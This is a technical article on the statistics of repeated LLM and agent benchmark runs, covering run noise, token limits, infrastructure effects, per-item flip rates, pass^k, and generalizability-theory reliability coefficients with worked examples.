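Testers usually limit the number of tokens in an answer, and a model that reaches the limit stops before giving its result. The limit can therefore change a score even when the model's choice of words stays the same. When Verma varied only this limit on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The two runs of a retest would normally share a limit, but a tight one can still add noise. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same AIME problem typically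 varied by about 9,000 tokens between setups, so an answer that finishes in one run may hit the limit in the next.

The program that extracts the final answer also affects the score. Verma scored one saved set of GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and searching for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because that rule often picked up intermediate results. A fixed rule adds no randomness, but it can give different scores to answers that differ only in phrasing, so some apparent run noise may come from the extraction rule. Testers can check for this if they save the full text.

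For agents, the list also includes the computer they work on. Each task typically runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model under six allowances on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Under the strictest, the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed from infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% failed this way, and the model's score was 6 points higher.

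Raising the allowance to three times the recommendation cut the errors to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the attempts saved from errors would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The higher limits made the test easier by letting the agent install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline allowance added only 1.54 points.

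Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with generous time, processor and memory limits, then used those runs to reset the limits, and they now report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. The tasks can also change. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of 89 tasks, some caused by changes to outside software since the benchmark's release. Repairing the defects raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, though the ranking hardly changed. A second run that downloads newer packages or uses the repaired tasks is no longer a retest.

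Testers have to decide in advance how to handle crashes and timeouts. Counting them as failures mixes infrastructure noise into the score. Rerunning only the failures is worse, because it gives the model a second chance only on items where its score can rise. A safer rule is to rerun an item only when the log shows an infrastructure error, whatever the score, and to publish the number of such errors. Timeouts are harder to classify, because either a slow server or a slow agent can cause one.

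### Drift over days and months

Anthropic's engineers noticed that agents' pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because heavier traffic on the servers slowed responses, but they didn't measure the effect. They suggest running a benchmark at several times of day and on several days.

Over months, the larger risk is that the provider changes the model. Lin considers silent updates the greatest threat to reproducibility at temperature 0, and cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial shifts on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

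Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached a less alarming conclusion about a different model and a different kind of test. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 44-item personality questionnaire every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024, during which OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another. On the five-point scale, average openness ranged from 4.01 to 4.23 and average agreeableness from 4.11 to 4.37. For each of the five traits, the researchers compared the highest and lowest occasions with the overall average. Of the ten differences, only the one for the highest agreeableness score was statistically significant.

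Huang and colleagues inferred that the updates had caused no variation, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two averages are equal. Individual answers could also have changed even though the averages stayed within a quarter of a point. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one long-superseded model over about four months.

Caches can have the opposite effect and make a retest look too good. Lin warns that some research software stores a model's reply and returns it when the prompt is repeated, which would produce perfect agreement without a second run. One suggested fix is to add a unique identifier to each prompt, but that changes the wording, so switching the cache off is better. The other kind of cache stores only the processed prompt, and the model still generates a new answer each time. Lin regards this kind as harmless, but Thinking Machines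 Lab explains that splitting a text into cached and new parts can alter the order in which numbers are added, and Verma found that it can change the generated text. A tester who controls the server should start every run with the cache in the same state.

### Which temperature to test

Testing at a temperature of 0 makes results look steadier, but it may measure behavior at a setting that nobody uses. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token and picks the right one 60% of the time at the temperature its users have. At 0 it is right on every run, so the tester records a perfect, stable score, while users get the wrong answer 40% of the time. If the model picked the right token only 40% of the time at the users' temperature, it would be wrong on every run at 0. Testing at 0 therefore hides the variation users see, and it raises the scores of some items and lowers those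 of others.

In Larsen's data, 454 combinations of model and request produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 attempts. Among these, the median number of attempts expected before the first such answer was two. This matters for safety because someone who can resend a request cares more about that number than about the label at a temperature of 0. Lin notes that one deterministic setting may not represent a system's behavior. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference as the default.

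A temperature of 0 is still useful for testing a product that runs at 0. It is also an easy way to find faults in the testing software, because any variation that remains must come from something other than sampling. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a higher temperature where resources allow, and FP32 where only one run at 0 is possible.

They also warn that rounding affects sampled scores, but their evidence for this is weaker. For the Qwen-based reasoning model, the average of 16 sampled runs on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across setups of 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 points in FP32, where rounding should hardly matter. Much of that spread is probably sampling noise. Most studies should therefore take their main measurement at the temperature users will have, with enough repeats to average out the noise.

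### A protocol for the repeat

1. Fix the exact model version, the full prompts, any worked examples and their order, the temperature and other sampling settings, the token limit, and the scoring program. The order of examples is easy to overlook: Verma got scores from 35.8% to 69.8% on the same 1,000 questions by rearranging five examples.
2. Give each run a different seed where the temperature is above 0, and record it.
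3. On your own hardware, log the serving software and its version, the attention package, the numerical precision, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the cache settings. Through an API, log the model name, the date and time, and any version information that comes back with the response.
4. For agents, log the guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, the time limit, and the versions of the tasks and installed packages.
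5. Save every raw answer with its length and the reason it stopped, before any parsing. Count infrastructure errors, timeouts and answers that hit the token limit separately from wrong answers.
6. Run several repeats close together, then do the same on other days and at other hours. When comparing two models, alternate between them so that a slow afternoon or a silent update affects both.
7. Compare the variation between days with the variation within a day, using the mean squares from the one-way ICC with days in place of models. With three runs on each of four days, the ratio of the between-day to the within-day mean square has to exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. A larger ratio suggests that something besides run noise changed, and the logs are the place to look for it.

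## Measuring the stability of a single item

This protocol produces a record of every item on every run. For an item scored pass or fail, the simplest description treats each run as an independent flip of a biased coin, with probability $p$ that the model passes. How often the result changes then depends only on $p$ and the number of runs.

### From success probability to flip rate

Two runs disagree if one passes and the other fails. Either order has probability $p(1-p)$, so the formula is the same as the earlier one for two tokens:

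$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

Three runs agree if all three pass, with probability $p^3$, or all three fail, with probability $(1-p)^3$. The remaining probability simplifies:

$$P(\text{three runs not all alike}) = 1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

For any number of runs $k$, the chance of at least one change is $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$.

| Success probability | 2 runs disagree | 3 runs not all alike | 10 runs not all alike | 20 runs not all alike |
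|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 3% | 10% | 18% |

An item with $p = 0.9$ has an 18% chance of counting as unstable in a study with two runs and an 88% chance in a study with 20. A published share of "unstable items" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

Two studies of coding agents show that a task's outcome can change when the same model attempts it again. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified four times, and 10.8% of the issues changed outcome at least once. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, includes an unintended retest. One configuration adds a simulated user who steps in only after a first attempt has failed, so the first attempts should match those of the configuration without the user.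 Between these two runs, at a temperature of 0, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed outcome for one model and 12.7% of 820 for another.

The percentages look alike, but the first covers four runs and the others cover two. If an item passes $c$ times in $n$ runs, the share of its pairs of runs that disagree is

$$\frac{2c(n-c)}{n(n-1)}$$

and the average of this over all items estimates the two-run flip rate, whatever $n$ is. Ma and colleagues report that the model solved 395 issues four times, 27 three times, 13 twice, 14 once and 51 never. The two-run flip rate from those counts is 5.8%, about half of the rates in *WatchPoint*. For three runs the share of issues that change is 8.8%.

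Dividing a three-run figure by 1.5 gives the exact two-run figure for every value of $p$. With more than three runs, the conversion depends on the mix of items. Going from two runs to ten doubles the figure for an item with $p = 0.5$ but multiplies it by almost five for one with $p = 0.99$. Studies should publish the counts for each item so that anyone can calculate the two-run rate.

### How little a few runs reveal about one item

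The natural estimate of $p$ is the share of runs that passed, and its 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near $p = 0.5$, the 95% margin of error is 31 percentage points with 10 runs of a single item and 10 points with 100. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 384 runs.

The formula is unreliable when every run gives the same result, because the estimated error is then zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that identical results don't establish a true probability of 0 or 1. A better approach is to find the lowest $p$ that could plausibly have produced a pass on every run. Four passes out of four would still happen 5% of the time at $p = 0.47$. The corresponding value is 0.74 for ten out of ten and 0.86 for 20 out of 20. So some of the 395 issues that Claude solved four times are probably less stable than they look.

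Averages over many items are much more precise. Based on the spread of the item counts, the 5.8% flip rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, although hardly anything is certain about any single item. Four runs of 500 items are enough to describe how unstable a benchmark is, but not to publish a list of its unstable items.

### Steady totals and changing items

In the study by Ma and colleagues, the four runs scored 85.0%, 86.0%, 84.4% and 84.8%, all within a point of their average. Any two runs disagreed on about 29 issues, but the changes mostly canceled out in the totals. If the issues vary independently, the item counts imply a standard deviation of 0.76 points for the total, and the observed one was 0.68.

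The instability was also concentrated in 54 of the 500 issues; the other 446 had the same outcome in all four runs. If every issue had the same 85% chance of success, two runs would disagree on 25.5% of them rather than 5.8%.

The results were different when the model had to write a formal specification, a precise statement of what the repaired code must do, for each issue. The pass rate averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. But 118 specifications passed every time, 139 never passed, and 243 passed in some runs and failed in others, for a two-run flip rate of 27%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model's success on about half the issues is a matter of chance. Some of that chance comes from the scoring, though. Three language models audited each specification and decided by majority vote, and they split two to one on 18% of the specifications.

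Weaker agents show the same concentration at the low end of the scale. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four runs. The agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. The number of successes per task correlated at 0.92 between the sessions. Variation within tasks was 34% of what it would be if every task had the same success rate, which implies that two runs of the same task would give different results about 11% of the time rather than 31%.

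A small spread in the total score therefore doesn't show that individual items are stable. In *SWE-agent* (2024), a GPT-4 agent resolved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite on each of six runs, but it resolved 32.7% in at least one run. In *SWE-Doctor* (2026), the total had a standard deviation of 2 points over five runs, but the agent resolved 70% of the issues in at least one run and 40% in all five.

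### A benchmark built to measure instability

*What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) measured item stability with more runs than most studies. The benchmark consists of questions about venture-financing documents, such as what a company's investors receive when it is sold, each with an extract from a real filing. Twelve model configurations answered every item 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and Alam counted an item as unstable if any answer differed from the rest. After he removed items that were ambiguous or failed a check of their evidence, 427 remained.

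Of the 5,116 combinations of model and item, 91.3% gave the same answer on all 20 runs. That is very steady given how sensitive a 20-run test is, but stability differed greatly between models. The ten larger configurations changed their answer on 1.4% to 6.8% of items. The other two, both versions of a model with one billion parameters, changed theirs on 31% and 38%, and account for two thirds of all the unstable combinations.

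To see whether models are unstable on the same items, Alam took the five least stable items for one of the ten larger configurations and counted how many were among another's ten least stable. He did this for all 90 ordered pairs. The average overlap was 18.7%, which is 8.9 times what chance would give. That is strong evidence that the instability is partly shared, but on average about four fifths of one model's least stable items were not on the other's list, so a tester can't identify a new model's unstable items from an old model's reruns.

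Part of the overlap may come from how the models were served. The three configurations that Alam called directly through their makers' APIs overlapped by 57%, compared with 15% among those he reached through a commercial routing service. He describes this comparison as underpowered, since it includes only six ordered pairs.

### Answers that are not pass or fail

Pass/fail scoring can hide changes in the answer. In Alam's data, 6.3% of the combinations were never correct, but only about 5.3% gave the same wrong answer every time. The remaining 1% or so switched between wrong answers, yet would count as perfectly stable under pass/fail scoring.

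The usual measure for categorical answers is the modal share, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The tester first has to decide which answers count as the same. Alam gives the example of an item answered "\$1,250,000" 17 times, "1250000" twice and "\$1,500,000" once. The modal share is 85% if the answers are compared as text and 95% if they are compared as numbers. With few runs the modal share looks too high, as it did in Larsen's refusal data. The chance that two runs disagree avoids this problem and extends to several categories. If the answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, this chance is $1 - \sum p_j^2$.

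For numerical scores, including questionnaire ratings, the standard deviation across runs is the natural choice. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest scores from three attempts. This gap is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two runs, 1.7 with three and 3.1 with ten. On one group of 18 tasks, an agent in that study failed every attempt, so pass/fail scoring would have shown no variation, but its best and worst rewards on a task differed by 0.20 on average.

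Testers often convert graded scores to passes with a threshold. An item that scores near the threshold will often switch between pass and fail, even if its score barely changes. The choice of threshold can also affect rankings. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by the share of tasks they passed on all three trials, with a threshold of 0.75. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking largely intact, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.93, but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

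### Success on every repeat

Someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised may care less about its average than about whether it will succeed every time. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the probability of success on all $k$ runs of a task, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. If the agent succeeds on a single run with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, while one that succeeds on 99% has a 90% chance. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ runs, $1-(1-p)^k$, so it rises with $k$ while pass^k falls.

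With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the standard estimate is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The estimate of pass^8 is then 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. The estimate would have been 20% with nine successes and zero with seven. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also presents an alternative, which is to raise the observed success rate to the power $k$. This is smoother but too high. With ten runs, a true rate of 80% and $k = 8$, it would average 29% rather than 17%. It is better to average the standard estimate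 over many tasks, with $n$ well above $k$.

The average has to be taken over each task's own $p^k$. An agent that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. An agent with an 80% chance on each task has the same average success and a pass^8 of 17%. In *Bank-World* (2026), two models attempted each of 25 simulated banking tasks eight times:

| Model | Tasks never passed | Passed 1 to 7 times | Passed all 8 times | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
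|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 24.4% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 32.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |

Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for the other model, so it would score higher on pass@8. But it passed none of them reliably.

Some authors use the same notation for success on different instances of a task type, rather than on repeats of one instance. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that an agent with 78.7% average success handled all ten instances of only 40.6% of task types. The second figure therefore also reflects differences in difficulty between the instances.

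### Consistency in two studies of agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop computer. In ten attempts per task, a GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. In a separate experiment with three runs per task, they rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit. Dividing pass^3, the rate of success on all three runs, by average success gives the chance that an agent that has succeeded once will also succeed on two further runs.

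| Agent | Instructions | Average success | pass^3 | Chance of two more successes after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | Clarified | 68.1% | 57.6% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clarified | 73.1% | 67.3% | 92% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Original | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Clarified | 55.5% | 38.2% | 69% |

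With clearer instructions, GPT-5 and Claude succeeded more often and more consistently, while Kimi succeeded more often but no more consistently. The rewritten instructions drew on the tasks' scoring scripts, so part of the gain may come from extra information rather than from reduced ambiguity.

The researchers also tested three smaller agents at a temperature of 0 with batch-invariant inference, which should remove nearly all randomness from the model itself. Pass^3 rose for two of them, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Each agent's average success rate was still higher than its pass^3, so even with nearly repeatable text generation, some tasks succeeded on one run and failed on another, presumably because the screen or the timing differed.

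Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on GAIA's 165 questions and on 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 0 for a task that succeeds half the time, 0.64 at 90% and 1 when every run has the same result. With only five runs it is too generous, since a task with a true probability of 0.5 would score 0.2 on average.

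Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. A wider index that includes robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures also rose much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can attempt a task in more ways.

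A simpler possibility is that consistency depends partly on accuracy. If a model's average success is $a$, its consistency score can't fall below $(2a-1)^2$. A model that succeeds 10% of the time scores at least 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time could score 0. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of raw accuracy, but this one is not. A fair comparison would use models of similar accuracy, or show each score next to its minimum.

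Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluations report each task's variance across runs, for a practical reason that doesn't depend on the index. Of two models with equal accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a developer can study or exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Per-task variance would distinguish the two.

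### Are unstable items the ones of middling difficulty?

For one model and a pass/fail score, items of medium difficulty are the least stable by definition, because two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of passing, and this is largest at $p = 0.5$. But testers usually judge difficulty by other measures, such as a human rating or the average score on a group of items, and these predict instability poorly.

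GAIA's three difficulty levels can be used to test whether items of middling difficulty are the unstable ones. If they were, consistency would be lowest at the level where a model succeeds about half the time, and U-shaped over a wide enough range of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this pattern and mostly didn't find it. Consistency typically rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, depending on the model. The earlier figures from Mustahsan and colleagues show why. GPT-5 got 54% of GAIA's second level right, but two runs disagreed on only 13% of the questions. They would have disagreed on about 50% if GPT-5 had an even chance of getting each question right. Most of the level's questions were ones that GPT-5 nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

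Alam also reports that the answer changed at least once in 447 combinations of model and item, but only 99 of these had a success rate between 30% and 70%. In the other 78%, the model usually got the item right or usually got it wrong, with exceptions in fewer than 30% of the 20 runs. A two-run study would have missed the instability in many of them.

It is less clear whether anything besides difficulty makes an item unstable. When Alam compared only items of similar difficulty, the overlap between models was still 5.6 times chance. However, that group contained 407 of the 425 items in the comparison, so the restriction can't have controlled for difficulty very well. He lists "Instability is not merely difficulty" among the claims his benchmark could not support.

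Defects in the items are one plausible cause of instability. Models changed their answers on 25.5% of the items that failed Alam's check and 8.7% of those that passed. Many of the failed items had extracts that lacked the necessary evidence. Alam predicted that adding the evidence would bring instability below 16.1%, then recut the extracts for ten items to include it. Instability fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, a change well within the noise, and he withdrew the claim that missing evidence was the cause.

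A faulty test can make an item switch between pass and fail even when the answer stays the same. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had test suites that gave inconsistent results for an identical solution. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a solution that didn't sort its output passed on some runs and failed on others. Testers can easily detect this by scoring each saved answer several times before they attribute the inconsistency to the model.

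## Why reliability usually falls from domain to subscale to item

Ma and colleagues' four runs of SWE-bench Verified had totals within two points of each other, although any two runs disagreed on about 29 issues. The totals were close mostly because averaging over many items shrinks run noise. But averaging also shrinks some of the real differences between models, so reliability depends both on the number of items and on whether some models are consistently better across items or each model is better on different ones.

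### Where the variance comes from

Classical test theory puts everything that isn't true score into a single error term. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, describes generalizability theory as an extension that uses the analysis of variance to split up that error. The score of model $m$ on item $i$ in run $r$ becomes a sum:

$$X_{mir} = \mu + a_m + d_i + q_{mi} + e_{mir}$$

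Here $\mu$ is the average over all models and items, $a_m$ is the model's ability relative to that average, and $d_i$ is how easy the item is. The term $q_{mi}$ is how much better or worse the model consistently does on this item than its ability and the item's easiness predict. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that has memorized a particular question. The run error $e_{mir}$ changes from run to run.

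These four terms have variances $M$ (the model part), $D$ (item difficulty), $I$ (the model-by-item part) and $E$ (run noise). For pass/fail items, $E$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all models and items, so it is half the two-run flip rate.

Suppose $M = 0.01$, $I = 0.04$ and $E = 0.10$ on a pass/fail test. The models' true accuracies then have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and two runs of the same model disagree on 20% of the items. If the average accuracy is 70%, the total variance of a single answer is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, which leaves 0.06 for $D$.

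Item difficulty does not add error to comparisons between models that take the same items. As Anand explains, the models share that difficulty, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. Difficulty does count as error if the models take different items, or if the tester compares a score with a fixed pass mark and wants the result to hold for other items.

### Two coefficients from the same parts

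Averaging a model's score over $n$ items and $K$ runs leaves the variance of the ability term at $M$, because that term is the same in all of the model's answers. The average also includes $n$ separate model-by-item effects, which contribute $I/n$ to the variance, and $nK$ separate run errors, which contribute $E/(nK)$. The variance of the averaged scores across models is therefore $M + I/n + E/(nK)$.

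On a retest the items are the same, so each model keeps its particular strengths and weaknesses on them. Only the run errors change. The two sets of scores therefore have $M + I/n$ in common:

$$\text{retest reliability} = \frac{M + I/n}{M + I/n + E/(nK)}$$

The online tutorial *Generalizability Theory* gives the rule used for the numerator. If the tester treats the items as fixed, the averaged model-by-item variance becomes part of the universe score, the theory's counterpart of the true score.

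With a new random set of $n$ items, the models' strengths and weaknesses on the old ones no longer help. The scores on the two sets have only $M$ in common, which gives the generalizability coefficient for new items:

$$\text{reliability for new items} = \frac{M}{M + I/n + E/(nK)}$$

This coefficient can never exceed retest reliability, and the difference between them is the part of the error that a retest can't detect. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated data, gives a similar example with models as raters. Three models, each with four prompts, rated how appropriate language learners' responses were. Agreement across five runs was 0.91 to 0.94, and run noise made up only 6.7% of the variance. Rerunning one model would never reveal the largest source of error, which was disagreement between the models about which responses were better (9.5%).

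### The worked example

For ten items and one run, the stable variance is $0.01 + 0.04/10 = 0.014$ and the noise is $0.10/10 = 0.01$, so retest reliability is $0.014/0.024 = 0.58$. The table gives the same calculation for a single item, a ten-item subscale and a 100-item domain score. Its standard deviations (SDs) are in percentage points.

| Items | SD of stable differences | SD of run noise, 1 run | Retest, 1 run | Retest, average of 5 runs | New items, 1 run |
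|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 31.6 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Reliability falls toward the single item because noise grows faster than the stable differences between models. From 100 items to one, the stable differences roughly double, because each model's particular strengths and weaknesses on an item are no longer averaged with those on other items, but run-to-run noise grows tenfold.

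A low coefficient for a subscale is therefore not evidence that its items are worse than the others. In this example, all the items have the same properties, yet retest reliability is 0.58 for the subscale and 0.91 for the whole test.

Repeating runs raises retest reliability more than reliability for new items. With unlimited runs, retest reliability would reach 1 even for a single item, but reliability for new items could not exceed $M/(M + I/n)$, which is 0.20 for one item and 0.71 for ten. If each model took its own random set of ten items, differences in item difficulty would also count as error, and single-run reliability for new items would fall from 0.42 to 0.33.

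The formulas treat all items as interchangeable, but in real subscales they often aren't. A model that does unexpectedly well on one chemistry question may also do well on the others. If all ten items of a subscale shared half of $I$, that half would not average out within the subscale, and the subscale's retest reliability would be 0.76 instead of 0.58. A subscale can even be more reliable than the total if the models differ unusually widely on it or answer its items unusually steadily.

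### What Spearman–Brown assumes

The standard formula for the effect of test length is much older than any of this. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910. If a test has reliability $\rho_1$, a test $n$ times as long has

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the same formula that converted the reliability of one run into that of an average of several runs. Testers also use it to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its two halves. Stanford AIMS Lab uses it to explain how benchmarks with a hundred items can rank models stably even though a single graded answer can have a reliability of only about 0.09. For 100 such items, the formula gives a reliability of 0.91.

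The formula is exact for two of the comparisons in the worked example. It predicts that retest reliability for one item rises from 0.33 with one run to 0.71 with five, and that reliability for new items rises from 0.07 with one item to 0.42 with ten and 0.88 with 100. But it overestimates the retest reliability of a longer test. It predicts a rise from 0.33 with one item to 0.83 with ten and 0.98 with 100, when the true values are 0.58 and 0.91.

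The prediction is too high because the formula assumes that items differ only in difficulty and noise. If that were true, the stable differences between models on one item would be the same on every item, and averaging would preserve them. In the example, only 0.01 of the 0.05 in stable variance is common to all items. The other 0.04 is specific to each item, and its contribution to the variance of the average shrinks as the tester adds items.

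In the other direction, the formula underestimates reliability. From the 100-item value of 0.91, it predicts a retest reliability of 0.09 for one item, less than a third of the actual value. Testers therefore have to measure the reliability of single items directly, because they can't infer it from the reliability of the total.

The next table holds single-item reliability at 0.33 and varies only how the 0.05 of stable variance is split between $M$ and $I$. All values are for one run.

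| Stable variance | 1 item | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 0.05$, $I = 0$ | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| $M = 0.01$, $I = 0.04$ | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| $M = 0$, $I = 0.05$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With $M = 0$, the number of items cancels:

$$\frac{I/n}{I/n + E/(nK)} = \frac{I}{I + E/K}$$

Adding items shrinks the stable differences between models and the noise at the same rate, so a longer test is no more reliable on a retest than a single item. The error falls from 31.6 points for one item to 3.2 for 100, but the models' true scores move closer together just as quickly. Reliability for new items is zero at every length because all the models are equally able across the wider pool of questions, so their order on one set does not predict their order on another.

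$M$ is never exactly zero for a real set of models, but it is close to zero when the models are closely matched, because of restriction of range. On MT-Bench questions scored from 0 to 5, Anand found that the variance between systems was 0.044 and the system-by-item variance was 0.286, more than six times as large. Differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the total variance, and for 2.8% when Anand compared only current frontier models.

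The choice of items also affects reliability. Anand built another set from questions on which systems' scores varied widely in a trial. The variance between systems was 0.456, ten times as large as on MT-Bench, but the system-by-item variance also rose, to 0.474. Anand notes that questions that separate systems well also tend to rank them in different orders. Even so, the ratio of $I$ to $M$ fell from about 6.5 to about 1, so each question in the new set contributes much more to a ranking that will hold on other questions.

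### A check on 50 models

A collection of questionnaire answers allows a rough test of these formulas. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models a large set of psychological questionnaires written for people. Each request contained one item with its instructions and answer scale, and the models answered at a temperature of 1.0. Some items appeared twice in the set, so the models took an unplanned retest of those items.

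Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires, appeared twice with identical prompts. Of the 150 combinations of model and item, 139 had valid answers both times, and 70.5% of those pairs matched exactly. The correlation between the first and second answers, standardized within each item, was 0.550. Exact matches can be this common despite a modest correlation when most models choose the same answer.

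Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers over these items, the averages from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.915. The average was much more reliable than the single item, as expected.

Spearman–Brown, however, predicts 0.98 for 35 items from a single-item value of 0.550. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.98 and 0.915. With 50 models, a correlation of 0.915 has a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.95. The interval around 0.550 starts at about 0.42 if the 139 pairs count as independent, and even 0.42 gives a prediction of 0.96.

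The formula with a model-by-item term can fit both figures. If a single answer has a variance of 1, excluding item difficulty, a correlation of 0.550 means that $E = 0.45$ and $M + I = 0.55$. A correlation of 0.915 for 35 items requires $M$ to be about 0.13 and $I$ about 0.42. Roughly three quarters of the stable variance would then be specific to particular items, close to the four fifths in the worked example. A fresh set of 35 items from the same pool would give a correlation of about 0.84.

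This is weak support, because the two correlations come from different items. Three anxiety items are a poor basis for a claim about items in general. Most of the 35 probably come from one questionnaire about mental images and inner speech, which appeared in the collection twice under slightly different names. The two versions share 33 item texts. Models may answer these questions less consistently than questions about anxiety. If so, the single-item value for the imagery and speech questions would be lower than 0.550, and Spearman–Brown would predict less than 0.98.

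The 35 items also don't provide a strict retest. The models saw each item without the rest of its questionnaire, but the questionnaire's instructions may have differed between the two presentations. Any effect of the instructions would lower the 0.915 and make $I$ look larger than it is. Averaging could also cancel real differences between models if some of the items are worded in opposite directions. Calculating the correlation separately for each of the 35 items would be a much better test, and anyone can do this because Plisiecki and colleagues have published their data.

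### Why run noise needs repeats

Suppose model A passes item 1 and fails item 2, while model B does the reverse. The pattern is all model-by-item variance if both models would repeat these results on every run, and all run noise if each result was a coin flip. A single run gives the same data in both cases. Stanford AIMS Lab calls model-by-item variance and run noise perfectly confounded when there is only one answer for each model and item.

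*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt, ran each item once per version of the prompt. It acknowledges that the variance it measured within items includes any run noise, so some of the apparent prompt sensitivity could be ordinary variation between runs.

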